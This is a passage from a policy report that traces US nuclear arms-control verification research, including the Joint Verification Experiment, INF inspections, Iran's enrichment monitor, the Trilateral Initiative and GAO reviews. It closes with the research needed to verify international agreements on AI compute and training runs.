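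This is the best American example of long-running research that was ready for a negotiation. The military sponsored the research because it wanted to know about foreign nuclear tests whether or not a treaty banned them. The Department of Energy was also a major funder by fiscal 1997, with $69.6 million for test-ban research, including $45.1 million for satellites and $11.6 million for seismic methods. Just after negotiations ended, support for university and other outside researchers fell from about $12 million a year to $8.8 million.

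### The Joint Verification Experiment

American officials came to suspect that some Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Seismic records could not easily settle the matter, because the same explosion produces stronger waves at some sites than at others. Richards and Zavales give a formula for each side's main test site, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

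- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

By these formulas, a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have a magnitude of about 6.08, the same as a test of about 470 kilotons in Nevada. An analyst who ignored the difference between the sites would have concluded that the legal Soviet test was about three times the limit. American analysts did allow for a difference, but they disagreed about how large it was.

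In August and September 1988 the two countries tried a more direct method. They let each other's scientists measure one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk from close by. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and its speed indicated the yield.

Los Alamos had developed the cable system for American tests, so it was available as soon as the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign scientists in. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The delay is hard to blame on technology, since the American method had existed for much of the 1980s, and Soviet willingness to open a test site was the more important change.

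### Missile inspections under INF and START

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the newer SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Inspectors had to tell the two missiles apart without opening their canisters. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. At Soviet bases, American inspectors could check for this difference with a neutron detector. At the Votkinsk plant, which assembled the SS-25, they relied on an X-ray machine.

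Inspectors arrived at Votkinsk in July 1988, less than seven months after the signing, but the X-ray machine did not start operating until early 1990. The basic technology was old. Laboratories had used neutron counters for decades, and industry had long used X-rays to look inside large objects. It took time to turn this technology into equipment that the Soviet Union would admit, to agree on how to use it and to find inspectors. The United States did much of this in haste after the signing, starting in January 1988, when it set up an agency to run the inspections.

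It is hard to say how much the earlier research contributed. The Department of Energy budgeted mostly by technical task, so there is no figure for what the United States spent preparing for this treaty.

START left more time for research. Talks began in 1982, the two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991, and inspections started in 1995. The Defense Nuclear Agency was already paying for research on START verification in 1990, and inspectors could reuse what they had learned under the INF Treaty. They also kept the neutron detector, using it under START and New START on objects declared non-nuclear.

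None of this equipment had to prove that a warhead was genuine, which made the technical job much easier.

### The enrichment monitor in Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The online enrichment monitor, or OLEM, measures the enrichment level while uranium gas flows through a pipe. NNSA's *OLEM* (2016) explains that a detector outside the pipe counts gamma rays from uranium-235, while other sensors measure the gas's temperature and pressure.

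The monitor needs the extra sensors because a high count can have two causes. Suppose gas at 3% enrichment produces 3,000 counts in a given time. Gas at 6% would produce 6,000 counts at the same density, but so would 3% gas at twice the density. The monitor works out the density from the temperature and pressure, then calculates the enrichment. Inspectors who relied on samples could wait up to three weeks for a result.

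American laboratories had worked on this kind of measurement for decades. *Development of an enrichment monitor for the Portsmouth GCEP* (1983) describes a monitor that Los Alamos was designing for a planned centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes another Los Alamos monitor, which IAEA inspectors used at an older plant there from December 1997 to October 1998.

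In early 1999 Oak Ridge installed a related instrument at Novouralsk in Russia, as Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues report in *Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown*. The instrument measured the flow of uranium-235 while the plant diluted weapons-grade uranium for sale to the United States.

NNSA says that OLEM was originally meant to monitor this American–Russian agreement. This is probably a loose way of saying that OLEM and the equipment used to monitor the agreement have common origins. An Oak Ridge test report, *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*, connects OLEM's design to the IAEA's June 2006 plan for safeguarding centrifuge plants.

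Staff did carry experience from one project to the next. José March-Leuba of Oak Ridge co-wrote the paper on the Novouralsk instrument. He also worked with Younkin and Garner on *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, an account of OLEM's design from about 2013. The National Academies' argument for steady funding depends on this kind of continuity.

Prototypes of the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) had been field-tested by October 2014, before the final deal with Iran in July 2015. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues were due to present the results at an IAEA symposium that October. James Ely, a physicist on leave from PNNL, led the IAEA team that turned Oak Ridge's prototype into a small number of production units, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). The agency installed OLEM at the Natanz enrichment plant while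 preparing for the deal to take effect in January 2016, as World Nuclear News reported in *Implementation day for JCPOA*.

*Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, a 2016 paper by IAEA specialists Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, credits several years of development by the Department of Energy and the US Support Program, through which the United States assists the agency. GAO lists OLEM among NPAC's safeguards projects.

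OLEM shows that equipment developed before a deal can be in use within months of its signing. But the IAEA wanted the monitor for centrifuge plants in general, so its developers did not have to count on an agreement with Iran. The deal did not depend on OLEM either. GAO notes that the IAEA had used older enrichment monitors, and inspectors could have kept taking samples, although they might have taken longer to detect a breach.

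Good monitoring also could not preserve the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2020 Iran had announced that it would no longer observe any of the limits, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Work on the technology continued, and in August 2025 PNNL took an OLEM successor to a British test centre. The successor is designed to separate the gas's signal from that of uranium deposits inside the pipe, which make OLEM's readings less certain over time.

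### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute. They wanted a way to place surplus weapon material under permanent IAEA monitoring. The United States had put twelve tonnes of uranium and plutonium under the agency's safeguards in 1993, but it could take that material back at any time.

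Shea, who ran the IAEA office responsible for the project, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties considered four options, from the easiest, accepting only material in unclassified forms, to the most demanding, monitoring from the point when a warhead came off its missile. They chose to accept classified components without trying to prove that the components came from warheads, so even complete success would not have confirmed that an object was a warhead.

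The joint working group could not find an instrument that could measure the material freely without picking up secrets, so it had to develop a system with an information barrier. For each container, the system would show whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

The three parties held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract. By November 2001 Washington and Moscow had nearly agreed on a model text, but Shea writes that the new Bush and Putin administrations gave the project less support than their predecessors had. A separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had already drawn political attention away. In September 2002 the parties declared the work complete and left each government to make its own arrangements with the IAEA, but neither government did so.

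Accounts differ on how ready the system was. The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. But Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists three unresolved issues:

- how each party could make sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment;
- what the inspections would cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year;
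- when, if ever, the IAEA could stop monitoring the material.

The later history of the equipment supports Mayhew's more cautious account. American and Russian laboratories kept working on a prototype and did not demonstrate it until 2009. It satisfied Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have had to check it for itself. In 2002 the parties had a workable design that still needed years of engineering. They had developed measurements only for plutonium, although they had also hoped to cover uranium.

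This is the strongest case for having started the research sooner. Mayhew describes a trap in which governments neglect the technical work because they don't expect an agreement, and then lack the methods when one becomes possible. Both governments supported the initiative in the late 1990s, and the working group would have saved several years if it had had a tested information barrier in 1996. But the group also had to settle legal and financial questions, and the two governments might have lost interest anyway.

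### New START and limits on all warheads

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. The United States and Russia had suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The inspectors had proven equipment and a decade of practice, but they could not carry out inspections without Russia's consent.

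Shortly before New START's original expiry date in 2021, the United States and Russia came close to a commitment that would have required warhead verification. The first Trump administration wanted to cap all nuclear warheads, including those in storage. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze its total for a year if the United States added no further demands. The United States wanted a verifiable freeze, and the two sides did not reach a deal. The Biden administration extended the treaty in early 2021 without a warhead freeze.

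The two sides had no agreed method for verifying the total, so the episode fits the argument for early research. But the proposed freeze would have lasted only a year, and Russia had ruled out extra conditions. Even a finished warhead detector would have needed Russian approval, lists of storage sites and inspection rules, and the two sides could hardly have negotiated these in the few months left.

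In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He did not propose resuming inspections. NPAC's work on approaches to possible agreements with Russia and China prepares for future talks but is not evidence that any have begun.

### Whether politics comes first

A sceptic could argue that governments reach agreements when they want them and work out verification afterwards. The 1993 uranium deal between the United States and Russia fits this view. *HEU Transparency Program* records that its negotiators deliberately avoided the strict verification procedures of earlier treaties. Oak Ridge's flow monitor reached Novouralsk six years after the signing. The 2000 plutonium agreement covered 34 tonnes in each country and left IAEA verification for later consultations, which had not taken place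 when Shea wrote about it in 2008.

In a database of 128 arms-control treaties, Wan and colleagues counted seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. American spending on verification research did not fall in the same way. DNN R&D's predecessor received more money in 2002 than in an average year of the late 1990s, so a lack of research funding can hardly explain the drop in agreements. The counts come from a two-day research event and depend on how participants classified each treaty, but the drop is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

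The test-ban talks are harder to explain by politics alone. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all apparently favoured a complete ban, and disagreement over inspections helped to prevent one. Politics still shaped that disagreement, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections.

Verification methods clearly affected the content of the 1963 treaty, which left out underground tests. After ten months of stalemate over inspections, the three governments opened talks in Moscow and agreed on the text within two weeks. The existing methods made a quick agreement possible, but only on a limited treaty.

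### Technical doubts as reasons to refuse

Opponents of an agreement can cite any uncertainty about verification as a reason to reject it. In 1959, American critics of a test ban pointed to the muffling theory and the new earthquake estimates. The Soviet delegation rejected unwelcome American data on the grounds that the seismometers were not the model specified at Geneva.

Richards and Zavales explain why technical evidence so often fails to settle such disputes. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network will detect, but whether that is good enough is a political judgement, so someone who does not want a treaty can always ask that the network detect even smaller explosions.

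Doubts about monitoring were probably not the main obstacle to a complete test ban, because better methods did not revive the talks in the late 1960s. Governments resumed them only briefly in the late 1970s and then not until 1994. When the US Senate rejected the resulting treaty in 1999, opponents again cited verification, even though monitoring was by then much better than officials had demanded in 1963. The military had a separate reason to oppose a complete ban, since the Joint Chiefs had made continued underground testing another condition of their support for the 1963 treaty.

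The original doubts may still have been sincere. In early 1959 seismologists had usable records from very few underground explosions and could not yet know that their earthquake estimates were far too high. Richards and Zavales judged those estimates with more than thirty years of hindsight.

Research can also create new doubts. Latter's theory of muffled explosions gave opponents an argument they had not had at Geneva, and small test blasts then supported the principle. Vela planned to test the theory with a larger explosion for $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, which suggests that a country trying to cheat would also have struggled. Answering a doubt properly can therefore take much longer than raising it, which is a reason to start research before negotiations begin.

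### How much a few cases can prove

OLEM shows that research done before an agreement can be ready in time, and the 1993 uranium deal shows that governments do not always wait for finished verification equipment. But these cases cannot show how often early research gets used. They are well known partly because they produced results, while many instruments that were never used are little known outside the laboratories. For comparison, only 17 of the 91 NNSA projects in GAO's sample had put a technology into use.

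The cases are also not fully independent. The INF Treaty, the Joint Verification Experiment, START, the uranium deal, the Trilateral Initiative and the test-ban text all date from 1987 to 1996, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, and those good relations may explain most of them.

A fairer test would follow every project the government funded in a given year, say 1985, to see whether a negotiator or inspector ever used what it produced. It would also list all the talks, including those that failed, and record which ones lacked a method that earlier research could have supplied.

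## What auditors and expert panels found

In 2017 congressional auditors traced 91 of NNSA's nonproliferation research projects and could confirm that 17 had put a technology into use. In 2021 an expert committee saw no sign of waste in the research and concluded that its budget was too small to cover important needs. The auditors followed technologies to their users, while the committee judged the quality and coverage of the research, so the two findings are compatible. Neither group estimated what the United States would have lacked without the programme.

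### What happened to 91 projects

GAO drew its sample from the 511 projects that DNN R&D and NPAC funded in fiscal 2012–2015. The auditors kept projects led by the five laboratories with the most money, left out university accounts, and in most fields considered only the best-funded quarter of projects. They then took one or two projects of each type, for a total of 63 from DNN R&D and 28 from NPAC. Because the sample was not random, GAO warns against applying the results to the whole programme.

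The auditors looked for three outcomes. A project advanced a technology if it improved the technology itself or the science behind it. It achieved a transition if people outside the project team received the technology for further development or use. It achieved a deployment if a federal agency or foreign partner was using the technology in the field.

| Field | Projects in sample | Advanced | Transitioned | Deployed |
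|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based detonation detection | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ground-based detonation detection | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Forensics | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection of weapons and material production | 17 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons and material security | 13 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Enabling capabilities | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| NPAC safeguards | 17 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| NPAC verification | 11 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
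| Total | 91 | 88 | 33 | 17 |

The first outcome is uninformative because it is so easy to achieve. A laboratory experiment or a publication could count as an advance, and the three projects that fell short had only assessed new uses for existing technologies. A transition is better evidence because it requires someone else to take on the technology.

Detonation detection and forensics, which have established users, produced nine deployments from 23 projects, while all the other fields together produced eight from 68. NPAC's verification group had one deployment, the Advanced Experimental Fuel Counter, which to judge by its name measures nuclear fuel rather than warheads. GAO also lists a DNN R&D project called "Warhead Monitoring Planning and Execution" as deployed, but does not say what it produced or who used it, though the user can't have been a treaty inspector confirming a Russian warhead.

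Fifty-five projects advanced a technology but did not hand it to anyone, for reasons that varied widely in GAO's examples. A gamma-ray camera at Oak Ridge was still a laboratory prototype. No user had asked for Livermore's hand-held neutron generator, which may have been a poor choice of project. NPAC's warhead imager, described earlier, was waiting for a treaty, as reserve research is supposed to. GAO does not report how many of the 55 projects fell into each of these groups, which a reader would most need to know to judge the programme.

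Another 16 projects transitioned to users without a confirmed deployment. In 13 cases the user still had work to do. The Defense Department, for example, received an instrument so early in its development that it needed to find more money to develop it. In the other three cases the auditors could not find out whether anyone was using the technology.

### NNSA's own records

The auditors had to assemble much of this information from interviews and project files, because DNN R&D did not consistently record whether anyone adopted its technologies. NPAC did track adoption, and could give GAO the deployment results of all its projects for the previous five years.

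NNSA officials offered several explanations for the gaps in the records. Users normally do the final engineering, sometimes years after a project ends, and one project's results may reach the field only through another project. Some uses are secret even from NNSA. The officials also said that project managers at the laboratories knew the outcomes and could supply them when asked. Some gaps are therefore to be expected, but that doesn't justify leaving the information with individual scientists, who eventually retire or change jobs.

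In 2011, GAO criticised the office's published performance measures for relying on a classified requirements document, a problem that better records of deployment would not have solved. One measure gave a cumulative percentage of progress towards better warhead monitoring and several other capabilities, with no explanation of what 100% would mean. NPAC published a measure for its safeguards work but none for verification.

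NNSA has since acted on GAO's 2017 recommendations, and Congress wrote similar requirements into the 2018 defence act. According to GAO, DNN R&D reported in February 2018 that it had reviewed 441 projects and counted how many had led to a transition or deployment. It also introduced a close-out report for every project, a template for the laboratories' final reports, and unclassified measures in its technology roadmaps for 2019 to 2026.

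GAO now lists both recommendations as implemented. The office's own counts would be more useful than a sample of 91, but GAO's public record does not include them.

### Whether 17 in 91 is a poor result

Seventeen in 91 is 19%. GAO's sample has a different mix of fields from the full programme, and adjusting for that lowers the figure only slightly, to about 17%, but can't correct for GAO's preference for large projects. Within DNN R&D, the auditors also generally picked the projects that had started earliest, which had the most time to reach a user.

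Other features of the sample could make the figure too low. Of the 88 projects that advanced a technology, 51 were still running, and some may have reached a user later. GAO found no statistically significant difference between running and finished projects, though it could easily have missed one in a sample this small. The auditors may also have missed some secret uses.

Counting projects can mislead too, because projects differ greatly in cost. Only two of the ten space-based projects had produced a deployment, yet NNSA spent most of that field's money on production. Two large projects that put sensors on satellites could easily matter more than eight small ones.

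For research held in reserve, low deployment is harder to interpret. A method reaches the field only if a treaty needs it and the method is ready at the time:

deployment rate = chance that a treaty needs the method × chance that the method is ready when needed

Suppose a funder develops ten methods, each for a different possible treaty, and each treaty has a 10% chance of being signed within twenty years. Even if all ten methods work, the funder should expect only one to be deployed. A second funder also develops ten methods, and each is certain to be deployed if it works but has only a 10% chance of working. Both funders have an expected deployment rate of 10%, even though the first is doing a far better job.

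So no single deployment rate is reasonable for the whole programme. Explosion detection and IAEA safeguards projects have users waiting for them, so a funder can fairly expect a good share of the mature ones to be deployed, and should want an explanation when they aren't. Warhead confirmation has never had a treaty in which it could be used, so even a perfect programme would have had no treaty deployments. GAO accepts that a higher deployment rate does not necessarily mean a better programme.

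Laboratories can also use this argument to excuse bad research. If a laboratory can answer every question about results by pointing out that no treaty exists yet, Congress cannot tell a useful reserve from a collection of instruments that would fail in the field, so it needs to know how ready the methods are.

### Measuring readiness without a treaty

The technology readiness scale is a starting point, but a technology held in reserve can't reach the top level, which requires actual use. The scale also measures only whether an instrument works, not whether a host country would allow it near a warhead.

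A funder could instead hold regular trials. Consider the imaginary plutonium counter from earlier sections, now fitted with an information barrier. Every two years, NNSA could announce a mock treaty and give a laboratory six months to prepare an inspection at Pantex. A separate team would act as the host and hide some fakes among the genuine objects. NNSA would then record:

- how long the laboratory took to get a working counter to the site;
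- how many fakes it caught and how many genuine objects it wrongly rejected;
- whether the host's security officers would have let the inspectors use it;
- how much of the work depended on one or two people.

If the counter caught all of 20 fakes, it could still miss up to about 14% of fakes, or one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than one in twenty, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Few warhead methods have had anything like that many independent trials, and the university experiments described earlier mostly tried a handful of fakes.

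The National Academies committee recommended an American testbed for warhead verification that would suit trials like these. University, laboratory, industrial and foreign researchers could experiment there on real and substitute materials, and red teams would try to defeat the verification methods.

Such trials would be expensive, and NNSA would want to keep the details secret because a list of successful fakes would help anyone trying to cheat. It could still publish the preparation times and overall pass rates. The trials would be better evidence than a developer's own assessment, though they would not show whether a rival would trust the equipment.

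### How early to involve users

GAO's *Nonproliferation R&D* (2002) had already found that, of the programme's three research areas at the time, only nuclear explosion monitoring had a formal way to find out what users needed. Its requirements began with a classified presidential directive, and its managers signed statements of work with the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests. This was easier because some test-ban treaties contained detailed monitoring procedures.

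The other two areas were proliferation detection and defence against chemical and biological attack. Their managers said much of their research was too early-stage to involve users. They thought users focused on immediate problems and could not set requirements for a technology that might not work.

Advisory committees in 2000 and 2002 both urged NNSA to talk to likely users as early as possible, although the 2000 committee accepted exceptions for exploratory work. The 2002 committee noted that brainstorming with users sometimes produced ideas for new technologies.

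The managers had a point about exploratory research, but it did not explain all the gaps the auditors found. More than half of the 124 proliferation detection projects had plans that lacked potential users, a timetable or a detailed statement of work. One project at Livermore, on detecting nuclear material in transit, received $1.2 million in 2002 with no users, schedule or spending plan on file. Scientists doing exploratory research may not know who will eventually want a detector, but they should be able to explain how they will spend the next year's money.

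All 13 agencies that GAO consulted found the programme's technology useful, but GAO had gone to agencies that already used it, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Officials at five of the agencies said NNSA had offered them technologies they had not requested and did not find particularly useful, though they were glad to learn what the laboratories could do.

Some users wanted faster results. An official at the Air Force centre argued that long projects were more likely to lose staff and never reach a user. NNSA's research managers replied that they could meet urgent requests only because of earlier long-term research. The enrichment monitor used in Iran supports their argument because it drew on decades of work. But GAO was writing in the year after the September 2001 attacks, and many of the urgent requests concerned terrorism. The Washington transit authority, for example, wanted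 a way to decontaminate a subway system. These requests do not show that verification research should have been shorter-term.

Nearly two decades later, the National Academies committee suggested a compromise. It said researchers should consider users' needs, especially from step three of the readiness scale, when a concept has moved beyond the earliest studies. Users should then give more precise requirements as the technology matures.

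No one currently uses warhead-verification instruments, so NNSA has no users to consult. The Defense Department would supply the inspectors, but the committee saw little formal communication between the department and NNSA about arms-control technology. One reason was that the research branch of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the department's inspection body, had moved away from the subject. The committee wanted the department to appoint an organisation that knows how countries store and deploy warheads and has learned from past inspections. This organisation would represent the inspectors of a future treaty by helping to set requirements for NNSA's instruments.

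### The National Academies' recommendations

Congress ordered the National Academies reviews and the Department of Energy paid for them. The committee prepared its 2021 report during the pandemic and, according to the report's preface, gathered its evidence by video in two months. It had no classified briefings until the second phase, which began that August and also included site visits. The public version of the final report, published in 2023, is a summary.

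Six of the 13 original members worked at national laboratories or had retired from them. They knew the research well, but they may also have been inclined to favour more of it. According to the National Academies, Jill Hruby, the first chair, left during the study to run NNSA, and her deputy, Corey Hinderstein, left to run its nonproliferation office. They could therefore act on recommendations they had helped to write.

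#### Planning

No single body coordinates the departments that share responsibility for monitoring and verification. The committee found that officials discussed long-term needs informally and irregularly, so researchers had no shared list of problems to expect in ten or twenty years.

The National Academies committee asked the National Security Council and the White House science office to set up a permanent planning process with two main parts. The government would update its strategic plan for nuclear defence research every four years, with timelines and measures of success. An external advisory board drawn from the laboratories, universities, industry and user organisations would recommend research priorities for the next ten to twenty years or more.

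In 2021 the National Academies committee was not sure whether the government already had a suitable process. By the final report it had learned of several coordination arrangements, but it concluded that they still fell short and repeated its recommendation.

An advisory board could argue for warhead verification in the annual competition for research money. But it could only advise, and NNSA would still have to pay for the work.

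#### Research gaps

The committee described NNSA's arms-control research as a "modest portfolio" and judged that methods of confirming warheads were not ready for practical use. It listed several other problems that a future treaty might raise:

- detecting highly enriched uranium and high explosives as they pass through a gate, since American and British researchers had made good progress only with plutonium;
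- tagging and sealing warheads in storage sites where inspectors have limited access;
- letting inspectors into sensitive buildings without exposing secrets;
- telling nuclear missiles from conventional versions of the same missile.

The National Academies committee wanted verification research to be a core part of NNSA's nonproliferation programme "regardless of the international environment". NNSA had sorted its research into baseline, advanced and stretch scenarios, and the committee advised working on all three at once where possible, because the advanced and stretch topics would take longest. It also noted that the United States had no lasting joint research on verification with Russia or China, and urged the government to resume technical experiments with Russia as soon as possible.

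The committee thought highly of the research it saw but called the research community insular and much of its work "evolutionary". It recommended drawing more on companies and on the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The committee also found that DNN R&D relied on the laboratories to support early work, partly from their internal research funds, before committing its own money. This may be one cause of the problems, because it favours ideas that a laboratory already likes, and an outsider with a better idea may have nobody to pay for the first test.

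#### Testbeds and people

The committee called NNSA's testbeds cost-effective but wanted more researchers to be able to use them. It also praised the new stewardship programme, and counted both the testbeds and the programme as significant progress since *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies*, a 2014 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The committee asked NNSA to look at least ten years ahead in its yearly assessment of which skills and facilities it needs to maintain.

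The committee also supported the university consortia, but could not tell whether they were meeting the government's needs, because NNSA had no benchmarks to compare their results with. The laboratories paid most of the cost of supervising student interns, and the committee thought DNN R&D should fund the mentors. It wanted the office to track what happens to consortium research after the universities hand it over.

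#### What changed

By 2023 some of the recommendations had "gained traction", according to the National Academies preface. Its examples were more attention and money for future arms-control monitoring, and congressional interest in expanding the testbeds. Later budgets fit this account. The stewardship programme has grown, and NPAC's refurbishment of the Pantex building would provide part of what the committee wanted from a warhead testbed. But Pantex is a working weapons plant, so opening it to foreign and university researchers will be difficult.

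It is hard to know how much of this the committee caused, because NNSA had started the stewardship programme before the first report, and agencies readily adopt advice to expand what they already do. A better test of the committee's influence is whether the government accepts the less convenient advice, such as having an outside board comment on its priorities.

### Conflicts between the reviews

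The reviews largely agree that researchers need closer contact with users and better measures of success. They agree less about money. In 2021 the National Academies committee concluded that the research programme could not meet all its important needs on its budget. A decade earlier, GAO had found that NNSA's nonproliferation programmes spent only about half of their available money each year from 2006 to 2010, and carried over an average of more than $1.5 billion a year.

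The committee could still be right despite the carry-over, which covered all of NNSA's nonproliferation work, much of it unrelated to research. NNSA had also already committed much of the money to future spending. But the carry-over does mean that a larger budget might not produce results quickly. The committee left the size of any increase to its final report, but the recommendations in the public summary do not include an amount.

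The committee's statement that it saw no evidence of waste also needs some caution. It worked for two months, made no site visits and received a great deal of information from the officials who ran the programme. That was probably enough to recognise good science, but not to judge whether a particular project was worth its cost.

Some users in 2002 thought the research was too long-term, while the committee in 2023 had the opposite concern, that urgent threats were crowding out preparation for later ones. Priorities may have changed in those twenty years. Neither review worked out how much the government should spend on short-term and long-term research. With a regular planning process, officials would at least have to decide.

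### What nobody measured

None of these reviews estimated what would have happened without the programme. The Air Force needs to detect foreign nuclear tests, so it might have paid for some of the deployed technologies itself. But a project that deployed nothing may have trained an engineer who later built something useful, and GAO's count would not include that benefit.

The comparison suggested earlier for student fellowships would also work for research proposals. An evaluator could take the proposals that fell just above and just below NNSA's funding cutoff and follow them for ten years. If the laboratories developed most of the rejected ideas with other money, NNSA's funding would matter less than its list of successes suggests. If the rejected ideas mostly disappeared while similar funded ones reached users, that would be good evidence that the funding made a difference.

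This comparison would work best for subjects with regular users, such as safeguards. For warhead verification, the evaluator would have to compare readiness, perhaps in trials like those described above. The comparison also could not measure the value of the whole programme, because the rejected scientists would still have worked in laboratories that decades of NNSA funding had helped to build.

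## Who pays for AI verification research now

Governments, companies and charities have announced hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety since 2025. Most of that money is not for AI verification, which means checking whether a state or company is keeping agreed limits or rules on AI. NNSA also wants money to test AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons and to help control exports of advanced chips, but neither activity would let one government check whether another was keeping a promise.

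Demand for verification tools grew during 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support developing them, and in September the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on advanced AI.

### What the research covers

Training one of the most advanced AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, usually in large data centres. The chips give inspectors something physical to find, count and monitor. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four questions:

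- Did the developer produce the declared model and its outputs in the way it claims?
- Does the model have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous knowledge?
- Do the declared jobs account for everything that the known data centres did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Inspectors would have to answer these questions without copying the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, so a company would guard them much as a government guards a warhead design.

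The RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and describes six largely independent "layers" of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips keep a reliable record of the jobs they run | A country may not trust chips from a rival's suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
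| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, while a separate guarded computer re-runs samples of the declared jobs | Methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, confidential channel | A small, loyal group of cheaters may stay silent |
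| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and surveillance | Other countries may not be able to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that using several would guard against weaknesses in any one. Satellite images and public records could also help, for example to find hidden data centres. Chip sales records might show inspectors how many chips a country should have.

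The paper also warns that verification can do harm. A network tap could leak a company's secrets, and a system that lets outsiders switch off chips would give whoever controls it a great deal of power. The paper proposes limiting inspections to very large computing jobs and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### What researchers have not solved

A simplified example shows some of the difficulties of checking a declared training run. A company saves a copy of its unfinished model at regular points, which divides the run into 1,000 stretches. Inspectors repeat a random sample of them on a computer cluster that both sides guard. If the company falsified 100 stretches, repeating 20 would have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one false stretch, and repeating 44 would have about a 99% chance.

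Chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, which a cheater could exploit. A company might also write code or choose data that passes the check while hiding the job's real purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

Repeating declared jobs also can't reveal undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors have to compare the work a data centre declared with the work it could have done. Suppose its chips could complete 100 units of work in a month at full speed. Real jobs always complete less because chips spend time waiting for data. If the power meters show that the chips were busy all month, and the inspectors know that the declared type of job should have yielded 40 units, a declaration of 30 leaves 10 unexplained. But if they can only estimate the expected yield as between 30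 and 50 units, the company could spend a quarter of the month on a secret project and claim that its declared jobs were inefficient.

Better models of how efficiently each job should run would narrow that range. Baker and colleagues include this problem in their list of research needs, along with several others:

- showing from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job;
- checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design;
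- designing suitable taps, sensors and tamper-proof cases for servers;
- building small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure;
- getting manufacturers to adopt verified security designs in their leading chips.

The authors expect that a determined state could probably get around the first three layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. The other three depend less on new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Even a perfect check would show only that a company had followed the agreed technical rule, not that the rule makes AI less dangerous.

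### How long the research might take

Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every obstacle they identified, but they do not estimate in their summary how many years the work would take. They indicate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could come first, because these need relatively little preparation. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing data centres once the devices and the analysis are ready. Security features in chips would probably take longest to spread, because manufacturers must first adopt the designs and data centres may then have to replace their existing chips.

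These judgements come from people who have studied the problem, but many of the technologies don't exist yet, and nobody has seriously tried to defeat some of the others. These researchers want investment, pilot projects and "red teams" that try to cheat. Any estimate in years would be little more than a guess until red teams have tried.

Politics also affects how soon states can reach agreements. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect the United States and China to take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. They point out that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide even the information needed for a simple channel for reporting AI incidents.

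### Who funds related work

The word "verification" in a grant programme's description can be misleading. Computer scientists use "formal verification" to mean proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. Others use "verification" to describe how AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, check each other's claims. Either kind of research may eventually help to verify agreements, but neither is designed for that.

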